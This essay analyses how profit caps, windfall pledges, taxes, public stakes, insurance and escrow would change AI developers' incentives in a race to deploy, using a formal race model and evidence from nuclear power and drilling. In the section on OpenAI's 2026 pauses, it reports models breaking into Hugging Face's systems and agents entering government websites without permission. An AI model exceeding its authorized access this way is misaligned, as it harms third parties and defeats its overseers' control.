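A profit cap creates the strongest incentive to understate profits once investors have reached it, because they can keep every dollar that the contract fails to count. A pledge with a 50% rate comes next, since each uncounted dollar saves the company 50 cents, compared with 21 cents under the American corporate tax. Neither the cap nor the pledge creates this incentive while profits are far below the threshold, as they are at every AI developer today. Shares in a listed company with many outside owners create the weakest incentive to understate profits. Shares in a company that its founders control are much less reliable at discouraging it.

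We don't yet know whether developers with opaque accounts are also more likely to hide safety problems. *Ownership structure and tax aggressiveness of Chinese listed companies* cites research that links aggressive tax avoidance to managers withholding bad news, but none of the studies here measures accidents or skipped tests. A complicated group of affiliates might make it harder for outsiders to find out who controls a model, but simple accounts can leave out a lot too. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's accounts showed no debt and only $46 million of capital spending in a quarter, although the company depends on enormous data centres. A developer could also publish flawless accounts without disclosing a failed safety test. With so few large developers, it would be hard to tell a real connection from chance.

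## Which claims slow the race to deploy?

A developer that keeps honest accounts and does not seek risk may still release a model too early because a rival is about to release one. The earlier example comparing a careful release with a fast one did not include rivals. A public share could ease the pressure from rivals if it reduced the advantage of winning over losing.

### How the race model works

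Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race between developers to build the first very powerful AI system. Each developer has a capability, a number that stands for its talent, money and other resources. Chance sets this number somewhere between 0 and a maximum. The developer then chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions take time, so

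score = capability − safety,

and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the chance that its system works as intended. If the winner chose 0.25, there is a 75% chance of a disaster, which costs every developer everything.

A developer values winning without a disaster at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity, which is how bad it thinks that victory would be, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If enmity is 0.8, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.2.

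Suppose two developers have capabilities of 0.35 and 0.15, and both know it. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win with any level below 0.4. Winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to the follower, and losing is worth only 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so it cuts its precautions. The leader then has to cut its own. The cuts stop when the leader's safety level reaches 0.25. The follower would then need a level below 0.05 to win, and losing is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so it gains nothing from another cut. The leader wins, with a 75% chance of disaster.

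With full information like this, the winner's safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity, here 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take full precautions and still win.

If the maximum capability is 0.4, the average capability gap between two developers is a third of that, or about 0.133. The winner's average safety is then 0.133 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.167, so the average risk of disaster is about 83%.

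The model is more useful for showing what makes a race more or less dangerous than for forecasting the risk. The 83% depends on the assumed maximum skill of 0.4. At that maximum, skill counts for much less than shortcuts, because the best possible developer is only 0.4 ahead of the worst, while dropping all precautions gains a full point. With a maximum of 2, the risk would be 35%. If the maximum stays at 0.4 but five developers compete instead of two, the risk rises from 83% to 92%, because the two best are usually closer together.

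Information can make the race more dangerous. If the two developers knew neither their own capability nor each other's, the risk would be 75%. If each knew only its own, the risk would be 85%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that complete ignorance is always the safest of the three cases.

### What a pledge changes

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this model a pledge that the winner will give away a fraction τ of the prize. "Donation enmity", again from 0 to 1, measures how bad a developer finds the use of the donated money. At 0.2, a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to the developer.

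Suppose both developers pledge half the prize to a cause with a donation enmity of 0.2. A safe victory is now worth

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9 to the winner, and

½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5 to the loser.

The winner has given up a tenth of the value of winning. But losing is worth two and a half times as much as before, because half of the rival's winnings now go to something the loser largely approves of. The developers behave as if their enmity had fallen to (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. If e is enmity and d is donation enmity, the general formula is

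effective enmity = e(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd).

The lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster from 83% to 70%. If the donation enmity is 0.8 instead, the risk falls only to 80%:

| | Value of winning safely | Value of a rival's safe victory | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 83% |
| Half pledged, donation enmity 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 70% |
| Half pledged, donation enmity 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 80% |
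| Half pledged, donation enmity 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 83% |

In the last row, the developers think the donated money does no good. The pledge then halves the value of both winning and losing. Losing is still worth a fifth as much as winning, so the follower would cut its precautions in the same circumstances as without a pledge. Cutting profit by the same proportion in both outcomes therefore doesn't make developers more careful, because the pledge works only by making losing more valuable relative to winning.

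Larger pledges reduce the risk much more. The Windfall Clause's illustrative rates would take about 8.5% of a $2 trillion profit, and a pledge of that size would reduce the risk only to 82%, even with a donation enmity of 0.2. A 90% pledge would reduce it to 22%. A 100% pledge would reduce it to zero, because the developers would no longer care which of them won.

### Would developers agree to it?

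Developers might gain from a pledge even though it costs them money. Without one, the race in the example has a 17% chance of ending safely. A safe ending is worth 1 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser, or 0.6 on average, so each developer can expect 0.10. With half the prize pledged and a donation enmity of 0.2, the chance of a safe ending is 30% and its average value is 0.7, so each can expect 0.21, about twice as much.

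If donation enmity is 0.8, each developer can expect only 0.08 from pledging half, so both would refuse. But they would agree to pledge everything, because that would remove the risk of disaster, and a prize they value at 0.2 is better than the 0.10 they can expect without a pledge. Bova and colleagues find that the largest pledge is often the most attractive one, and that developers have more to gain from it when the race is more dangerous.

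The gains depend partly on what rivals do, so Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs it. They also ask whether a developer would want to leave once it knew it was ahead. In the example with capabilities of 0.35 and 0.15, the leader can expect 0.25 without a pledge. With a 79% pledge and a donation enmity of 0.2, it could take full precautions and expect 0.84. A leader is sure to lose by staying in only if it is so far ahead that it would have been completely safe anyway. Other leaders might still want to negotiate a smaller pledge, but they would usually prefer the original pledge to none.

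O'Keefe and colleagues, by contrast, expect companies to become less willing to sign as their prospects improve. They mostly describe benefits such as goodwill, which may no longer matter to a company close to a windfall. In the race model, the benefit of signing is a less desperate rival, which matters most near the end of the race. OpenAI's decision to give up its profit cap fits O'Keefe and colleagues' view better, but OpenAI's rivals had no similar cap, so the decision doesn't test an agreement that binds every company.

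### What if the winner chooses the causes?

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pledge to donate profits could make the race worse. In an ordinary company, most of the profit goes to investors, and a founder who runs the company might own a tenth of the shares. If the company gives away half its profit, the founder's share falls to 5% of the total, but the founder may also decide where the donated half goes. Many technology executives have strong political interests, and they could value control of a fund that size nearly as much as personal wealth.

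The losers might also be worse off if the winner spends its profits on causes they oppose. The chief executive of a losing company probably owns some of the winner's shares through an index fund, so profits that went to shareholders as usual would be some consolation.

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner and the loser feel the same way about the donated money. The model can be extended to let them disagree. If the winner's dislike of the chosen causes is w and the loser's is l, then

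effective enmity = [e(1 − τ) + τ(l − w)] ÷ (1 − τw).

Suppose the winner values its own causes as much as its own profit, so w is 0, and the loser dislikes them as much as it dislikes the winner's victory, so l is 0.8. With half the prize pledged,

[0.8 × ½ + ½ × 0.8] ÷ 1 = 0.8.

This is the original enmity, so the risk is still 83% and the pledge doesn't reduce it. If the loser thinks the winner's causes are as bad as a disaster, effective enmity rises to 0.9 and the risk to 85%. The essay's objection therefore holds in the model if rivals dislike the winner's causes more than they would dislike the winner keeping the money.

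The pledge by Anthropic's founders is of this kind if they choose the causes themselves. It may do a lot of good, but it gives the people who run OpenAI or Google little reason to care less about losing to Anthropic, unless they like the same causes.

The essay proposes that developers all name the same recipients in advance. It considers the United Nations, the American government and cash payments to everyone in the world, and finds none of them ideal. For example, the United Nations would probably waste a good deal of the money, and cash payments to everyone would be hard to organize. Giving the company's board a say over the donations would probably not help much, because many technology companies have weak boards.

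A commenter pointed out that O'Keefe and colleagues already wanted the money to go to a trust outside the developer's control. The essay's author agreed, but replied that no company seemed to have set up a binding trust of this kind, and that a company's managers would have a lot of influence over one.

Naming recipients in advance still helps somewhat even if each developer names a different one. Suppose each picks a charity that it values as much as its own profit and that its rival mildly dislikes, at 0.3. With half the prize pledged, effective enmity is 0.55 and the risk is 76%. That is higher than the 70% risk with a shared cause that both developers mostly like, but lower than the risk with no pledge.

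### Taxes and shares in the same model

None of these researchers studied taxes or public shareholdings, but the model extends to both. Under a tax, the government takes a fraction of the winner's prize and spends it on things the developers may or may not value. If they rate public spending at 0.2, a 21% tax has the same effect as a 21% pledge and gives a risk of 80%. Raising the tax to 40% lowers the risk to 74%.

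A tax has two advantages over a pledge. Every developer in the country has to pay it, so nobody needs to persuade rivals to sign, and the winner can't choose how the government spends the money. But a developer that thinks the government will waste the money has no reason to be more careful (see the last row of the earlier table). A public stake without voting rights has the same effect on the race as a tax of the same size.

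The shape of the claim can also matter. In the original model, a loser earns no profit of its own, but in a real market the second-placed developer would probably still make money. Suppose that, without a disaster, the winner earns $100 billion and the runner-up $40 billion. Suppose also that the developers place no value at all on how the recipient spends its share:

| Claim on both developers | Winner keeps | Runner-up keeps | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster |
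|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $40 billion | 0.60 | 78% |
| 30% tax or public stake | $70 billion | $28 billion | 0.60 | 78% |
| Half of profit above $60 billion | $80 billion | $40 billion | 0.50 | 73% |
| All profit above $60 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion | 0.33 | 60% |

A flat profit tax and an equity stake reduce both developers' profits in the same proportion, so they don't slow the race unless the developers care how the money is spent. A windfall clause or a profit cap takes money only from the winner, so it slows the race even if everyone considers the money wasted. A graduated profit tax would do the same. A token tax takes the same fraction of both developers' sales, so if their profit margins are similar, its effect is closer to that of the flat tax and the stake.

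This is a reason to prefer claims with a threshold, but only if the threshold is low enough to affect a race over one model release. OpenAI's first profit cap was probably too high to do that.

### One fund that owns part of every rival

A public fund that owned an equal share of every developer would get the same return whichever one won the race. As an owner, it would still have reason to avoid a disaster but no reason to rush. Whether this would change how the developers behave depends on how much influence the fund has over them.

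Suppose managers weigh shareholders' interests by their votes, and the fund has half the votes in both companies, as in Senator Sanders's bill. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 to the fund and 0.2 to the private owners, or 0.6 on average, so effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the risk falls from 83% to 67%. With 5% of the votes, the fund would reduce the risk only to 82%.

Economists already disagree about whether shared owners soften competition in ordinary industries. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that American airline tickets were about 3% to 7% more expensive because the same large asset managers were among the biggest shareholders of several competing airlines. To test this, the paper also used a merger between two asset managers, BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons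 unrelated to air fares.

In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) disputed the result. The original study measured common ownership by combining shareholdings with each airline's share of the passengers on a route. They found that the link between this measure and prices came from the passenger shares, not from who owned the airlines. Prices can affect how many passengers an airline carries, so the link is weak evidence that common ownership affects prices. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were consistent with each company pursuing only its own profit.

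Even if the airline result is right, it is about prices, and owners who want high prices don't necessarily want more safety tests. Nobody seems to have measured whether sharing owners makes companies slower to release dangerous products.

It is also unclear how shared owners would influence managers, particularly if the owners are passive. A chief executive whose wealth is mostly in one company's shares gains nothing when a rival does well, even if the company's other shareholders also own the rival. Amazon, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but that doesn't give OpenAI's managers a stake in Anthropic's success. Owners might influence managers through pay. In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023) found that managers' pay depended less on their own company's results where the main shareholders also owned rivals.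 But a fund with non-voting shares, as in Dean Baker's proposal, couldn't vote on pay or elect the directors who set it, so its shares would slow the race no more than a tax would.

A fund with votes could do more to slow the race, but competition law would probably limit it. The forum essay says that giving the windfall to investors in every AI company might reduce the incentive to race but would probably break antitrust law. Sanders's bill bans coordination, so his fund could presumably vote for longer testing at each company separately on public safety grounds, but it couldn't arrange for one company to slow down in return for another doing the same.

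A stake in just one developer could make matters worse. If the government accepted 5% of OpenAI and had no stake in Anthropic or Google, it would gain from OpenAI's victory and might lose from a rival's. It would have a reason to review OpenAI's models quickly and other developers' models slowly.

### Who paid for OpenAI's pause?

OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the new precautions would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. This resembles the trade-off in the race model, because a rival without these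 precautions could do the same training with less computing.

Anthropic said at the time that its most capable models didn't need a pause as long as it followed its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this might put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to go public. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of pausing voluntarily alongside rivals, but Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) says agreement may be hard to reach. A few days later, Altman said publicly that putting safety first would have a cost but would be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

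OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models again, from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had found that its agents sometimes exceeded their instructions, for example by entering government websites without permission. During this second pause, it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to weigh its greater persistence against unauthorized behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

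Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the September pause cost. Suppose it reduced OpenAI's value by $1 billion. Under the holdings announced in October 2025, Microsoft would lose about $270 million, the OpenAI Foundation $260 million, and employees and other investors $470 million. The Treasury would lose almost nothing as long as OpenAI is making losses. The people who benefit from the pause, such as those whose websites an agent might have entered, pay nothing.

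If OpenAI's value had fallen by $1 billion, a public fund with 5% of the company would have lost $50 million. If customers who left OpenAI had made Anthropic $600 million more valuable, a fund that also owned 5% of Anthropic would have recovered $30 million of that loss. OpenAI's employees, who mostly own shares in OpenAI alone, would have recovered nothing. A broad public fund can therefore be more patient than the people who decide when to release a model.

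The pause may have set OpenAI back less than the race model suggests. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI had so little spare computing capacity in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Computers that were not training models could perhaps serve paying customers. Anthropic also paused some training around the beginning of September, and Fortune (2026) observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety. If caution attracts investors or customers, it can help a developer as well as slow it down.

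OpenAI's pause suggests that a visible accident can slow a developer down. It doesn't show that a windfall clause, a profit cap or a public shareholder would, because OpenAI had none of these when it paused.

### What the model assumes

The model simplifies a good deal, and some of its results depend on the simplifications:

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| One developer wins the whole prize | Coming second costs less, so there is less pressure, but it returns with every new model |
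| Precautions always slow a developer down | Careful developers may win customers, so competition can improve safety |
| Nobody earns a windfall without risking disaster | A pledge also takes money from developers whose products are safe |
| Developers choose their level of safety once | They can respond to each other, by pausing together or by retaliating |
| The whole prize can be shared | Power and fame are harder to give away than money |
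| The winner keeps its promise | Rivals who doubt the promise race as before |

The assumption about sharing the prize probably matters most for the people who run AI companies. If money is only half of what they want from winning, pledging half the money means pledging only a quarter of the prize. In the example with a donation enmity of 0.2, the risk would then fall to 79% instead of 70%. Some developers may also want to win because they don't trust a rival to build AI safely, and donating profits wouldn't remove that motive.

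A pledge by the leading developer can help even if nobody else signs, but one by a developer that is behind does very little. Take the developers with capabilities of 0.35 and 0.15 again, and suppose only one of them has pledged half the prize, to a cause that both rate at 0.2. If the leader made the pledge, its rival minds losing less, and the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.40. If the other developer made it, the leader's safety rises only to 0.26, because that developer minds losing as much as before.

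A tax or public fund in one country is less likely to have this effect on a foreign rival. Money paid to the American Treasury would do little to make losing more acceptable to a Chinese developer. If the developer disliked that spending as much as an American victory, the leader's safety would stay at 0.25. A pledge that paid people in every country might work better, which supports the global scope O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind.

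Finally, the model assumes that every developer loses everything in a disaster, so each has a strong reason of its own to avoid one. In the earlier example, by contrast, the $60 million of harm from a failed release fell on outsiders. If the winner of a race could keep its prize after a disaster, it would have no financial reason to take precautions, however much of the prize it had pledged.

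## Harm to others, and ways to tie the public share to caution

Taking a share of a developer's profit may be the wrong way to prevent harm to outsiders. In the online exchange about the Windfall Clause, Larks, the former equity analyst, objected that being very profitable isn't a harm in itself. Companies both help and harm outsiders, and Larks thinks each kind of harm needs its own remedy, such as a carbon tax for carbon emissions.

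O'Keefe and colleagues, who had compared the clause to a fuel tax, replied that very large profits can do harm by making society more unequal. But they agreed that the clause isn't the best way to deal with harm from AI, and said that a tax on the harm itself, perhaps collected through insurance, would be better.

A profit pledge is less closely tied to harm than a fuel tax is. A driver who drives less pays less fuel tax and does less damage to the road. But a developer that skips a test may do more harm and earn less, while one that finds a cheaper way to run the same model earns more and does no extra harm. Even if windfall profits and serious dangers occur at the same time, a pledge based on profit doesn't reward a developer for choosing the less harmful of two plans.

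Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argue that a tax has to match a particular harm. A tax on the electricity that data centres use would encourage developers to use less of it, while a tax on the capacity they reserve would encourage steadier demand. Utilities already meter electricity, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Faivre and Cen think some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may not suit taxation.

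### What a safety test costs the owners

A public share can still affect how much a developer spends on safety, because it changes both what a test costs the owners and what they lose if a release fails. Take the fast release again, but give it a nine in ten chance of success. It earns $100 million if it works and loses $20 million if it fails, so a failure leaves the company $120 million worse off than a success. Another test would cost $1 million. It is worth buying if it lowers the chance of failure by at least

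$1 million ÷ $120 million = 0.83 percentage points.

With a 40% profit tax that refunds 40% of losses, the test costs the owners $0.6 million after the deduction, and a failure leaves them $72 million worse off. Dividing the cost by the loss still gives 0.83 percentage points, so their choice doesn't change. A 40% public stake has the same effect.

Other claims do change the choice. For the token tax, suppose the model brings in $200 million of sales if it works and none if it fails:

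| Claim | Average cost of the test, $ million | How much worse a failure is than a success, $ million | Smallest worthwhile cut in the chance of failure, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a pledge whose threshold is out of reach | 1.00 | 120 | 0.83 |
| 40% profit tax with refunds, or 40% public stake | 0.60 | 72 | 0.83 |
| 40% profit tax without refunds | 0.64 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 10% token tax | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
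| Half of profit above $60 million | 0.55 | 100 | 0.55 |
| All profit above $60 million | 0.10 | 80 | 0.13 |
| Society, counting $60 million of external harm | 1.00 | 180 | 0.56 |

The token tax discourages testing. The developer can't deduct the cost of the test from its sales, so it pays the full $1 million, while the tax takes part of what it would earn from a success.

A pledge encourages testing once profit is above the threshold, because the recipient then pays part of the bill. With half of the excess pledged, the owners would buy almost exactly the tests that are best for society, although that result depends on the numbers in this example. Under the full cap, a test costs investors nothing unless the release fails, so they would approve almost any test. But they would have just as little reason to object to other spending, such as a new headquarters.

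Some losses fall on the founder alone. Suppose a founder owns the whole company and would pay $12 million to avoid the disgrace of a failed release. Without a tax, the test is worth buying if it lowers the chance of failure by 0.76 points. With the 40% tax and refunds, the figure is

$0.6 million ÷ ($72 million + $12 million) = 0.71 points.

The state shares the cost of the test but not the disgrace, so the disgrace counts as much as a $20 million loss to the company. The state doesn't share the fame of releasing first either, so a founder who wants fame more than they fear disgrace may become less careful.

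Some of the effort of preventing failures also falls on one person. A manager who spends a weekend checking test results can't deduct that time. If the manager owns the company, a 40% public share lowers the financial reward for avoiding a failure from $120 million to $72 million, but the work is just as tiring. The smaller reward could lead the manager to take less care.

### What happened when nuclear plants had more profit to lose

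American nuclear power offers a test of this. From the late 1990s, as electricity markets opened to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. Regulators had let the utilities charge prices that covered their costs, so a shutdown may not have cost them much. The independent producers sold power at market prices and lost a large profit whenever a reactor was out of service. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

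*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at the reactors that were sold and at those the utilities kept, which removes nationwide trends. It also allowed for differences in size and technology. After the sales, the sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. Other researchers found that the sales also raised generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the reactors were running more, which could have led to more accidents.

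The improvement may be much smaller than it first appeared. Unsafe events are rare, so the original estimates were imprecise. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in this research and found a much weaker effect on unplanned power changes. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a comment published the same year. The most cautious conclusion is that a stronger profit motive didn't make the plants noticeably less safe.

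That may be because a strict regulator oversaw the plants. Hausman (2014) suggests in a summary of the study that the new owners improved maintenance because unsafe plants have to shut down, and thinks the result might not hold under weaker rules. An AI developer would face similar pressure if the government could take an unsafe model off the market. Hausman adds that owners might skip repairs at a plant close to permanent closure. Similarly, an AI developer about to run out of money might skip safety work. The study also couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe, for which the owners' liability is limited.

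### Companies that can't pay for the harm they cause

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses what happens when people can cause more harm than they can pay for. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that costs others $100,000 as if it cost only $30,000, because a court can't collect the rest. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on its safety.

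The legal rule matters too. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of doing $1 billion of harm, and a $5 million test would lower that to 1%. The test prevents $10 million of harm on average, so society wants it. But a developer with $300 million that is liable for any harm it causes saves only

1% × $300 million = $3 million,

and skips the test. If it is liable only when it has been negligent, and the court would count skipping the test as negligence, then skipping it costs

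2% × $300 million = $6 million

on average, while taking it costs $5 million and removes all liability. The developer takes the test. A developer with only $100 million would skip it under either rule.

The largest AI companies can pay for a good deal of harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it. Trout was less sure about start-ups, including Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion. Anthropic now has more than twice that in unspent funding, so only larger disasters would exceed what the leading developers can pay.

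A public share can make the problem worse by taking cash out of the company. If a developer pays $200 million in taxes or under a pledge, people harmed by its next release can't claim that money from the developer. An equity stake has this effect only when the company pays dividends or buys back shares.

Companies can also put dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions from those subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the subsidiaries spent less on pollution controls, not because they produced more. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports research linking each extra layer of corporate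 hierarchy with 39% more toxic emissions. The second figure is only a correlation, but the two findings together suggest that a levy or liability rule for AI should cover the whole corporate group.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can charge a company for the risk of a disaster before one happens. In the original example, the fast release has an even chance of failing and doing $60 million of harm to outsiders. If the developer had to insure against that harm, a fair premium would be $30 million. The fast release would then be worth $10 million to the developer, the same as its value to society, and the developer would choose the careful release.

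This works only if the insurer can tell the two releases apart. If it charged $15 million for either, both would be worth $25 million and the developer would be indifferent again. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance improves care only if insurers can observe it. Otherwise, insurance can reduce care. Shavell imagines a utility with $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover from an insurer that can't see how well it trains its staff. The utility then has less reason to train them well, because the insurer covers losses that would otherwise come out of the utility's own $200 million.

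Companies that can't pay for a disaster are unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

The best evidence comes from oil and gas drilling in Texas. A 2001 law required drillers to insure against damage they couldn't pay for themselves, and insurers set premiums partly by a driller's safety record, according to the American Economic Association. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small drillers' environmental record improved substantially afterward and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. A similar rule for AI might make the industry safer and leave fewer companies in it.

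Nuclear insurers judge care more directly, by having staff engineers inspect the plants. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reports that an engineering rating could cut a plant's premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) takes nuclear power as a model for AI. Under its proposal, developers would be liable for catastrophes up to a limit, even if they had not been negligent, and would have to insure against them.

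In the 2025 article, Trout warns that a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If it covered many small harms, insurers would exclude the catastrophic ones, as they mostly do now. If it let a company use an insurer it owned, Google and Microsoft would do that, and no outsider would judge how careful they were. Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance each, covering only named catastrophes.

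Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the amount insured for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or roughly 1% to 1.5% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. If the premium were $160 million and varied with safety as much as nuclear premiums did, a developer with the worst rating would pay $80 million a year more than one with the best. That would pay for a lot of testing, but it might not persuade a developer to delay an important model.

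Trout expects few insurers to offer this much cover on their own, and would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then lose money if another had an accident, so it would have a reason to share safety research and to object when a rival skimped on safety. But the developers might also agree to keep the insurer's standards low. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company didn't fund the research.

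A public fund that compensates victims is a poor way to encourage caution. American oil companies pay a fixed tax on each barrel into a fund for oil spills, and the tax is the same for careful and careless companies. Trout considers such funds the worst kind of insurance for encouraging care. A per-token tax on AI that paid for accidents would have the same flaw.

### Lower taxes for tested models

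A government could also use the tax itself to reward care. Suppose profit from a fully tested model is taxed at 20% and profit from any other model at 30%, with losses refunded. The careful release then leaves the developer $32 million and the fast one $28 million on average. The developer would choose the fast release only if its chance of success was above about 55%, instead of 50%. The tax rate on models that aren't fully tested would have to be about 47% to raise that threshold to society's two in three.

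A lower tax rate does little for a company that pays no tax, so OpenAI would gain almost nothing from the discount for years. But a 10% surcharge on sales of untested models would have cost it up to $1.3 billion in 2025. A safety condition might therefore work better in a token tax, even though that tax otherwise discourages testing.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares penalties with rewards in an economic model of AI suppliers and the businesses that use their models. Audits and fines increase safety spending but reduce profits, which may slow AI adoption. Subsidies increase safety spending and profits, but the government has to pay for them. A tax discount is a subsidy, and the surcharge works more like a fine.

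Taxes have a political advantage in the United States. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while a minority in the Senate can block most other laws. But the simple-majority procedure excludes measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and opponents would probably argue that a safety condition is such a measure.

The tax office can't judge whether a model is safe, so it would have to accept a tester's verdict. A developer could train its model to pass the known tests, or look for a lenient tester if it was allowed to choose. The banks that regulators approved for rescue money in 2008 similarly improved their official ratios while taking more risk.

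A surcharge also lets a developer pay to take the risk. That may be reasonable if the model sometimes gives bad financial advice. But if a model could help make a biological weapon, a tester who can detect the danger should be able to stop its release instead of raising the tax.

### Shares in escrow and deferred pay

In another design, the developer or its founders would place pledged shares with an independent trustee. They would get the shares back after, say, ten years without a serious incident, and lose them if one occurred, which puts more of the owners' money at risk. Owners with only $5 million at stake preferred the fast release, worth $47.5 million to them, to the careful one, worth $40 million. If they also had to forfeit a $15 million deposit when the fast release failed, the two would be worth the same to them. Any larger deposit would make them choose the careful release.

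Shares are an awkward deposit because their price is likely to fall after an accident. If a disaster halves the price, a $10 billion deposit is worth $5 billion when the victims need it. Government bonds would keep their value, but they would tie up cash that a developer might want to spend on computing power. The trustee also shouldn't cancel forfeited shares, since that would increase the other shareholders' portion of the company.

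An independent panel should decide what counts as a serious incident, because a public fund that received the forfeited shares would gain from calling a minor failure serious. The developer would have an even stronger reason to hide incidents. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring*, a study of French nuclear plants, notes that plant managers may not want to report an incident if their pay depends on it. Bizet (2017) found that monitoring by local groups led French plants to follow the reporting rules more closely but didn't make them take more care. A developer that reports more incidents under an escrow scheme might therefore just be more honest.

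Texas also shows that deposits can be too small. Oil companies there post bonds before they start work, and the amount depends on how many wells they have. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes a wave of bankruptcies that left wells unplugged, and quotes a campaigner who expects taxpayers to pay for plugging them. But large deposits can keep out good companies. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could do millions of dollars of damage but does only $100,000 on average. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude someone who could easily pay the $100,000.

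Deferred pay applies the same idea to executives. A company could hold back part of a chief executive's bonus for five years and pay it only if no serious incident occurred. The deferred part should be in cash rather than shares, because shares would also reward a successful gamble. After the financial crisis, European regulators made banks defer part of senior staff's bonuses. It is hard to tell whether this made the banks safer, because they also had to hold more capital.

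Such penalties can come late. Staff at Wells Fargo, an American bank, had spent years opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for before its board took back tens of millions of dollars from two former executives in 2017. Boards are also reluctant to punish the people they appointed, so an outside body would be a better judge of whether to release the money. An AI founder with $5 billion in shares is unlikely to delay a model to protect a $10 million bonus, so the founder's own shares would have to go into escrow.

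### A safety veto, or testing before release

A golden share limited to safety would need precise rules on when the state could use its veto. The rules could restrict the veto to the four risks for which Amodei wants mandatory testing (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three). Without such rules, an official could threaten a veto to win an unrelated concession, such as fewer restrictions on military use. The developer could try to avoid the veto by moving a project to an affiliate, or by releasing a new model as a series of small updates.

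There seems to be no study of whether golden shares make companies safer. A safety veto would work much like a licence, though, and there is some evidence on nuclear licensing. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors with longer reviews before they received an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. This correlation doesn't prove that the extra scrutiny made the reactors safer, but the longer reviews are the closest parallel to another month of tests before a model's release.

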